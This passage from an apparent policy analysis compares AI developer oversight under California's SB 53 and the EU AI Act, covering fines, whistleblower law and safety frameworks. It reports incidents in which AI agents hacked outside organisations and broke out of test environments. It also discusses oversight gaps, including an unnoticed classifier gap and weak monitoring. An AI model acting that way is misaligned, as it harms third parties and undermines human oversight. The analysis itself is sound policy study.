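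It had relied on cooperation until then. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its preferred first tool for checking compliance, and has said they will continue. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* also describes the first year's supervision as very cooperative. His firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the office, so he saw this first-hand but also has an interest in pleasing those clients.

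On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office asked how these companies protected their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of released models. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

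Companies must answer formal requests from the Commission. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, then fine the company if it still does not respond. Cal OES has no comparable way to make a developer explain an incident report.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers disputed whether the act applied, because it exempts some research and testing. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

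Up to early December 2026, the Commission's known enforcement steps were discussions and requests for information. It had not announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

### Fines in Brussels and Sacramento

The maximum fine under the EU rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 600 violations, each deserving the full penalty, to reach the same amount.

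This difference could change a company's decision. Suppose the company could make an extra $50 million by releasing a model without a required safety test. A single fine under SB 53 would take away at most 2 per cent of that gain. Under the EU rules, the company would expect to lose money if it thought the chance of the maximum fine of $600 million was greater than one in 12.

The threat is smaller than this calculation suggests. A regulator that has never issued such a fine is unlikely to start with the maximum, and signatories can expect more lenient treatment. Smaller developers benefit less from the percentage, because the maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

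### Disclosure to a regulator, judged by the two tests

On paper, the European system meets Bovens's definition of accountability more clearly than California's does. The company owes a duty to the AI Office, and the code requires it to assign responsibility for systemic risk to particular executives and board members or committees. The office can demand an explanation, run its own tests on the model and impose a large fine. The definition does not require the public to see any of this, because a regulator can be a forum.

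However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a confidential forum is working. In California, if a company weakened a safeguard in its published framework, a journalist could compare the old and new versions. Under the European code, the change might appear only in documents that the AI Office keeps confidential. If the office accepted a poor explanation for the change, a rights organisation might never learn that there was anything to challenge.

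People outside the AI Office can still start an inquiry. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes new complaint channels for members of the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers. But members of the public have to suspect a violation before they can complain, and secrecy makes that harder. Gao also reported that Benifei criticised the EU for learning from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and that he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

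For the outcome test, a specialised regulator has advantages over a public website. Companies can give it information that would help criminals or rivals if published, and it can act on that information without a lawsuit. This works only if its staff can understand what they receive. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 who work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. By comparison, California's Department of Justice had estimated that an earlier version of SB 53 would require eight new staff. But Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain considered the AI Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

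The requests of August and October 2026 are the best evidence so far of how the system works. The AI Office reviewed the companies' documents and asked for more when it found some of them insufficient. But a year after the duties began, it was asking basic questions about security and outside testing, which signatories were supposed to cover in their model reports. Either the reports contained too little information, or the summer's break-ins had made the office doubt their accuracy.

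It is too early to say whether the questions changed how companies behave. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission said in September it was evaluating recent security improvements at AI laboratories. The laboratories had other reasons to improve security after such public failures, so the improvements alone would not show that the AI Office had caused them. An order to fix a particular weakness, followed by confirmation that the company had fixed it, would be much stronger evidence.

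## Whistleblower protection in law and in use, 2025 to 2026

An employee may lose their job for telling the AI Office or Cal OES that a developer's account of its model is wrong. As the Right to Warn signatories complained in 2024, ordinary whistleblower law does little to protect someone who thinks a lawful product is about to hurt people.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, it prohibits employers from retaliating against workers for giving certain bodies information that the workers reasonably believe shows a violation of the law. The Attorney General also runs a hotline for such reports.

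Suppose that in 2025 a researcher found that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and the company decided to release it anyway. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not have stopped the company from firing the researcher for telling the Attorney General.

Some lawmakers had already closed this gap. New York protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. While the California Report was still in draft, a commentary published by the institute urged that the final version recommend protection for people who disclose risks to the public even when the company has followed its own policies.

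### Who can report what under SB 53

SB 53 widened the older protection in section 1102.5 partly by giving companies new duties. A developer now breaks the law if it hides a critical safety incident, ignores its published framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. Any employee, whatever their job, can therefore report these violations under that section.

The act also gives "covered employees" the right to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

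It is unclear exactly who the act protects. The Institute for Law & AI thought that it probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes, while a broad one could include anyone working on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. For whistleblowers, the act counts a theft that causes property damage as such an incident, but a company has to report a theft only if it causes death or injury.

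The danger must also fit the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which counts only large-scale harm from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a model might threaten hundreds of people through separate accidents without meeting this test. The definition's cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes an attack directed by a person, however large. An employee has to judge all this before speaking, and someone who gets it wrong may have no protection.

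Covered employees can take a warning to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES, which receives the companies' incident reports, is not on the list, but an employee who suspects a violation can still report it there under the older law. The act does not expressly protect anyone who goes to a journalist, an outside safety organisation or the public, even in an emergency. The Right to Warn signatories had wanted that protection for cases where other channels failed.

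A hypothetical case shows how these rules work. A risk evaluator, an engineer on the company's voice feature, and a contractor hired to attack the model all learn that the model can give expert help with a biological weapon. In one version, the company releases the model without breaking any law. In another, the company also lies to the public by saying the model has no such ability.

| Person who tells the Attorney General | The release is dangerous but lawful | The company has lied about the danger |
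|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | Protected | Protected |
| Voice engineer | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected |

The engineer could instead ask the evaluator to report the danger that isn't illegal. The contractor has fewer options. A court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but a specialist hired for three weeks of testing could hardly expect that.

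Ganz and Koch made the same criticism about outside evaluation organisations in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. A non-disclosure agreement can stop such an organisation from warning a regulator, or even the developer's own board.

### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Each month, it must update anyone who makes a report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. A board member could therefore learn of a danger that the managers responsible for a launch would rather not discuss.

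Anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only six people saw a test result, a report that mentions it has six possible authors. The Institute for Law & AI noted that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author. It also noted that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely raises a poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified and fired them.

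The rules of proof favour the employee more. If the evaluator reports a danger in March and the company fires her in April, citing poor work, she must first show that the report was probably one of the reasons. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That standard is much higher than "more likely than not", so she wins if the evidence about her work is evenly balanced.

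She can also ask a court to block the retaliation before the case is over. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An order that lets her keep working may be worth more than money two years later, because she keeps access to the people and documents connected with the danger. If the company appeals the order, it stays in force in the meantime. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

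California's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The institute expected an employee's own lawsuit, with damages and court orders, to deter companies more than the penalty would. Luskin was less confident about such lawsuits. She criticised the act for leaving out compensatory and punitive damages and a clear time limit for suing. She also expected lengthy litigation over what a successful employee could recover.

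### The charge that the protection is an illusion

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), the most prominent attack on these provisions, appeared on 29 December 2025, three days before they took effect. It compared SB 53 with federal laws for the aviation, motor vehicle and rail industries, which cover employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. Winshell argued that SB 53 covered fewer people, in narrower circumstances, and only after harm had occurred.

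Two organisations that had supported early drafts told the San Francisco Public Press they were disappointed. The Signals Network said the narrower definition threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended limiting protection to the narrower group. Companies had worried that insiders would reveal trade secrets or embarrass them unfairly, and he thought the risk grew with the number of people protected. The sponsors had tried to balance that concern against public safety. Senator Wiener said he believed the law protected reports made before or after harm, but he could not recall details of the late amendments. His staff did not explain who had asked for the changes.

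Wiener was right about the timing, because the act expressly lets covered employees report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the act uses that list to decide which employees are covered, not what they may report. Winshell's investigation is stronger on who is left out. The provision does not protect contractors, and a junior engineer may not know whether they are covered until a court decides. Rosenberg's complaint also has some merit, though the law requires a reasonable belief rather than a correct prediction.

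### A stalled federal bill

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had written to OpenAI in 2024 about its exit agreements, introduced a broader proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Three Republicans, including Grassley, and three Democrats sponsored the bill. MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a matching bill in the House of Representatives.

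The U.S. Senate bill covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". Violations include failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, so the danger need not involve an illegal act or threaten 50 people. The bill also covers independent contractors. All three hypothetical workers could therefore report the biological weapons risk.

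Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss under the bill, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. A company that fired an evaluator earning $300,000 and kept her out of work for a year would owe her $600,000 in back pay alone. This would be a small expense for a frontier developer, but it would reduce the financial risk she takes by reporting.

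The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had asked the committee responsible for the bill to support it. The bill was still in that committee in June 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The European directive and the AI Office's channel

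The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, before it had a law on AI. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through work. It covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. Since 2 August 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Whistleblower protection in Europe still requires a suspected breach of the law, but dangerous conduct is more likely to be illegal there. A company that released a model despite strong evidence that it could help with a biological weapon would probably breach its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. In California the same company might comply with the law by publishing an honest summary of the danger.

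The directive also protects people who go public if an authority has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. Its protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI thought this mattered in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

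The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can anonymously submit reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials. For the first eight months, however, the EU Whistleblower Directive did not specifically protect people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act.

Ganz and Koch thought American insiders might turn to Europe if California had no experts to hear them. They cited a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey may have attracted unusually distrustful people, but frightened employees are unlikely to approach an office they expect to misunderstand the problem.

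Employees outside the EU can use the tool, but they may not have the same legal protection. An employee in Dublin could rely on Irish law, which implements the directive. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same message, but SB 53 does not list a foreign regulator among the people to whom covered employees may report.

### What fraud cases teach about insiders and rewards

SB 53, the federal bill and the directive do not offer payment for useful information. Programs in other fields have paid for it for decades, and economists have studied the results.

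In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, auditors in 10 per cent, and the SEC, the financial markets regulator, in 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them or changed their duties significantly, or that they had quit under pressure.

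The economists then studied rewards by comparing health care with other industries. A US law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered, and health care companies do much of their business with the government. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. The rewards did not seem to produce more frivolous cases. The study could include only frauds that somebody had found, and health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

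Congress created a broader award programme at the SEC in 2010. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers by the programme with companies that already faced similar state laws. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 per cent less likely in the newly exposed group, relative to the others. This matters to safety advocates because the risk of being reported may make a company behave better even if nobody reports it.

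The SEC's experience also shows how much work reviewing tips can take. In the 2024 financial year it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 people. An office with a handful of AI specialists could not read that many reports carefully.

Like the insiders in the fraud studies, insiders at AI companies know things that outsiders do not and can lose their careers by speaking. However, an award set as a percentage of the penalty would be of little use under SB 53. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is too low to qualify under the SEC's rule. Even if California paid 30 per cent of it, the whistleblower would get $300,000, while equity in a frontier developer can be worth millions. The EU offers no award, though 30 per cent of its maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $180 million.

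If a danger is lawful, there is no penalty from which to pay a whistleblower. A government that wanted to reward such warnings would need a public fund and a way to judge them. In a fraud case, investigators can eventually check accounts and count losses. If an evaluator warns about a model and the company adds a safeguard, it may be unclear whether the warning prevented a disaster or the danger was never real. Paying only after a disaster would reward warnings that had failed to prevent it, and paying for every plausible warning could bring in more reports than the government could review. Quick court orders, payment of legal fees and protection from dismissal do not depend on a penalty, so they are easier to apply to harm that has not happened.

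### Three dismissals at OpenAI

No report made through SB 53's protected channels or the AI Office's tool had become publicly known by early December 2026. People may have used them without the public knowing, since SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and the Attorney General's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which accuses OpenAI of endangering the public, does not mention an employee's report in its opening paragraphs, though a prosecutor with a confidential source would have good reason to leave out such a report.

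The closest thing to a public test of whistleblower protection was a dispute over dismissals at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not identify the information or the alleged recipient, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company told CBS News that the researchers had broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

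The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter a week later. They denied mishandling information and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak in ways that used to be normal at the company. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that the three believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

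The two accounts lead to different results under SB 53. As safety researchers, the three were probably covered employees. If they did give secrets to an outside organisation, the act would not protect that disclosure, because its list of recipients does not include such organisations. But if they had also warned a manager about a catastrophic risk, and that warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. It could offer the alleged mishandling of information as an independent reason, and the case could then depend on whether its evidence met the high standard of proof.

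The public exchange did not settle these questions. Other employees learned that three safety researchers had lost their jobs after an investigation into how they handled information, and this may have given anyone unsure what SB 53 covers a new reason to say nothing.

### Coxon and Robinson leave in public

Two other people gave their warnings by resigning. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on model training at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, announced on X that he had quit. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

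Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any equity there. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company, although he still held equity in OpenAI. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared competition would lead it to cut corners in future.

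Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but people at Anthropic soon replied in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He then published a plan under which Anthropic would continue to build more advanced models, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

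David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, the kind of document that SB 53 requires. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he called OpenAI's culture "broken". He wrote that the company found problems by trial and error after releasing its products, and that this guaranteed failures that would grow as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported that he cited the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

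Robinson thought the problem was culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted laboratories to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

SB 53's protection did not fit what either man wanted to say very well. Coxon complained mainly about a race between companies, which a judge might not accept as a "specific and substantial danger". His job in model training may also have put him outside the covered group. Robinson probably belonged to that group, but his complaint was about a broken culture, which an employee cannot easily report as a particular violation. Both men also spoke to the public, and the act does not protect public statements. Both had already left, so their employers could no longer fire them.

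Insiders' public warnings show that some of the concerns they consider most important are about speed, incentives and habits, which no incident report form would capture. The warnings do not prove that the confidential channels failed, since a successful confidential report might never become known.

### A hearing about the dismissal

SB 53's employee protections are among the act's stronger parts on the accountability test. The developer has a clear duty not to retaliate and must meet a demanding standard of proof in court, and an employee can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. The protections do less well on the test for people outside the covered group, and a court may never hear contractors' claims.

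However, the court would be judging how the company treated the employee, not whether its model was safe. Even if the evaluator won her case and returned to work, the company could still sell the model she warned about if its framework allowed it. The Institute for Law & AI observed that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation. The public resignations drew attention to what the companies were building, but posts and essays do not oblige a company to answer particular questions.

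On the outcome test, the protected channels have an advantage over most of SB 53's incident reports because people can use them to give a warning before anyone is hurt. An evaluator could tell the Attorney General about a dangerous test result weeks before a launch. To act on the warning, whoever read it would have to understand it and have some way to change the company's decision. Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert, who would help it understand such warnings but wouldn't give it more power over the company's decision.

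The internal channel may do better, since managers and directors need no legal power from the state to delay a launch. If a board did so after an anonymous report, the measure would pass the outcome test, though the public might never find out. No such case is known so far. Anthropic's chief executive responded publicly to Coxon's resignation within days, but Coxon had revealed no hidden test result or failed safeguard, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a protected employee with such information could get a company to change its plans.

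## The first year of mandatory safety documents, 2026

Anyone can read the safety documents that SB 53 has required since 1 January 2026, unlike a whistleblower's confidential report. The law's supporters hoped that outsiders would use the documents to catch broken promises and notice dangers. Research on disclosure in other industries suggests when that is realistic.

### When published information changes behaviour

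In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared more than a dozen disclosure policies on subjects such as car safety and toxic pollution. They concluded that a policy works when people get information they can understand as they make a choice, some of them choose differently, and the company notices and improves its product or conduct to win them back. Publishing facts achieves little if readers have no decision to make with them, or if the company loses nothing when readers disapprove.

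Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County became the standard example of success. In January 1998 the county began grading restaurants, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, and many of its cities required restaurants to display the grade. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared places that adopted the grade cards with places that did not. They reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20 per cent.

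Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the last of these findings in 2019, using more hospital records and separate data on reported illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway. Other counties in the region showed the same apparent improvement without changing how they graded restaurants. The best-known evidence that disclosure protects health is therefore weak.

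The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider were more hostile to disclosure in general. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argued that it rarely helps ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. People receive too many documents, do not read most of them, and misunderstand many of the rest. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little and few people oppose it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought disclosure did harm when it replaced a rule that would have worked.

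AI safety documents do not meet most of Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, but someone choosing a chatbot can't compare developers on a common scale, because SB 53 lets each one invent its own. The people a model endangers may also never have chosen to use it, as when it helps someone carry out a biological attack.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is less damaging to SB 53, because the law does not depend on ordinary people reading the documents. A few specialist readers could be enough if officials, investors or business customers listened to them and the company had a reason to care.

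Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. The California working group had cited an earlier edition of the index. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers had made the test harder and added new companies. They also scored many things that SB 53 does not cover, such as the computing power used in training. The scores are useful mainly as a record of how open companies were before disclosure became compulsory.

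### When a company would hold back a model

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework for California and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European code. It covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Every category except manipulation has three tiers of capability. A model reaches tier 2 for weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches tier 3 if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one.

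OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the top tier. It promises to hold back a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable" levels, and it does not tie that limit to a tier. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier also involves a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI could therefore release a model able to hide attempts to evade human control, as long as it considered its safeguards sufficient.

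xAI had used numbers for the same decision in a risk framework of August 2025, four months before SB 53 took effect. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lied less than half the time on a standard honesty test. If a model answered six restricted requests out of 100, releasing it would plainly break the first rule. Two experts could look at the same result for an OpenAI model and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

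xAI's numerical limits make its promise easier to enforce, but they may not make its models safer. A model could lie on 49 per cent of the honesty test and still pass. A model that refused nearly all direct requests for dangerous information might still give it to someone who phrased the request more cleverly. An accountability-minded lawyer would probably prefer xAI's rule to OpenAI's, but a safety advocate would first want to know what each company had done when a model came close to the limit.

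OpenAI and Anthropic each have an older safety policy in addition to the frontier AI framework they wrote for California's SB 53. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which it uses partly for practices that go further than the law requires, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 makes only the frontier AI framework binding, so a company can reduce its legal risk by putting modest promises in the framework and more ambitious ones in the older policy, although the ban on misleading statements still applies.

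In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on internal use, and had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was low enough, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and pointed to sacrifices it had made for safety, including its support for SB 53.

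Amodei's defence is reasonable for a company that doesn't know what its next model will be able to do. But outsiders learn little from a promise that a developer can revise whenever it becomes burdensome. The gap over internal use is especially awkward for safety advocates. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, because it covers internal models only "in some cases", namely those where the models might get around human oversight.

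### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, compared what OpenAI had promised with what it released. Midas made its first complaint in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with high cyber capabilities, without the extra safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said Midas had misread the framework. According to OpenAI, it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", but it had explained what it meant in the safety report for the same model.

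Calvin thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Midas argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

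OpenAI could have published a revised framework with a justification, as SB 53 allows. Instead, when it reported on the model that might have broken a disputed rule, it used the report to interpret that rule. If companies can do this freely, outsiders cannot know what a framework requires until after a model's release.

In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Midas made a broader complaint, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Since publishing its new framework in May, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself, and then Astra, all without assigning them a risk tier. Its system cards also had no sections corresponding to the framework's four categories.

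The missing assessment of loss of control attracted the most attention, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The company had assessed Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which does not include an assessment of loss of control. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating, which is for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own.

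OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements.

The framework partly supports each side. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It also warned that its approach to manipulation was at an early stage, so the part of the complaint about manipulation is weak. However, OpenAI stated without these qualifications that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also stated that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

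If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, its transparency report should have included a summary of that assessment. If OpenAI made no such assessment, it appears to have departed from its own framework. Midas therefore had a good case on loss of control, even if OpenAI was never obliged to publish a tier number.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator is known to have ruled on either complaint. Midas itself cannot sue under SB 53. The Attorney General sued OpenAI that autumn, but on the wider charge of endangering the public.

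The complaints show how far public documents can go toward meeting the accountability test. Midas could point to a written promise and a legal penalty, and it got OpenAI to answer in public. But OpenAI was answering journalists, who have no power to demand its test results. Midas could have embarrassed the company in much the same way under a voluntary framework. The law adds the possibility that the Attorney General will ask the same questions and compel an answer.

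After seven months of compulsory disclosure, some legislators still could not tell whether companies were following the law. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had examined the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark does not prove that a company broke the law, and she may have been thinking more about incident reports than about frameworks, since the hearing concerned a cyberattack by OpenAI's models.

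California could make compliance easier to judge by deciding what a good framework looks like. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi and 12 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, listed how detailed frameworks must be among the choices the state still had to make. It also recommended that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and check companies' claims. People with these skills are in demand in both government and industry. One co-author, Michael Chen, had since joined Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's working group, had joined Anthropic.

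### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic went well beyond a summary in August 2026, when it published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covering its models from February to July, including unreleased ones. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a classifier, an automated filter, had a gap in its coverage that the company did not notice for eleven months.

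Outsiders could hardly have discovered these facts themselves. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz picked out others, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A rival could check its own systems for the same faults, so such disclosure might reduce risk even if no official reads it.

Outsiders still needed help to judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had reviewed part of the company's previous report, from February, which argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it.

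Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably, and dangerously, before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

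METR's October review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

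The three reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low, but their main reason differed from the company's. They relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. A model that isn't very good at deceiving people or evading controls can do only limited damage, whatever its goals. This reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so readers could not assume that the same assurance would hold for the next model.

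Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

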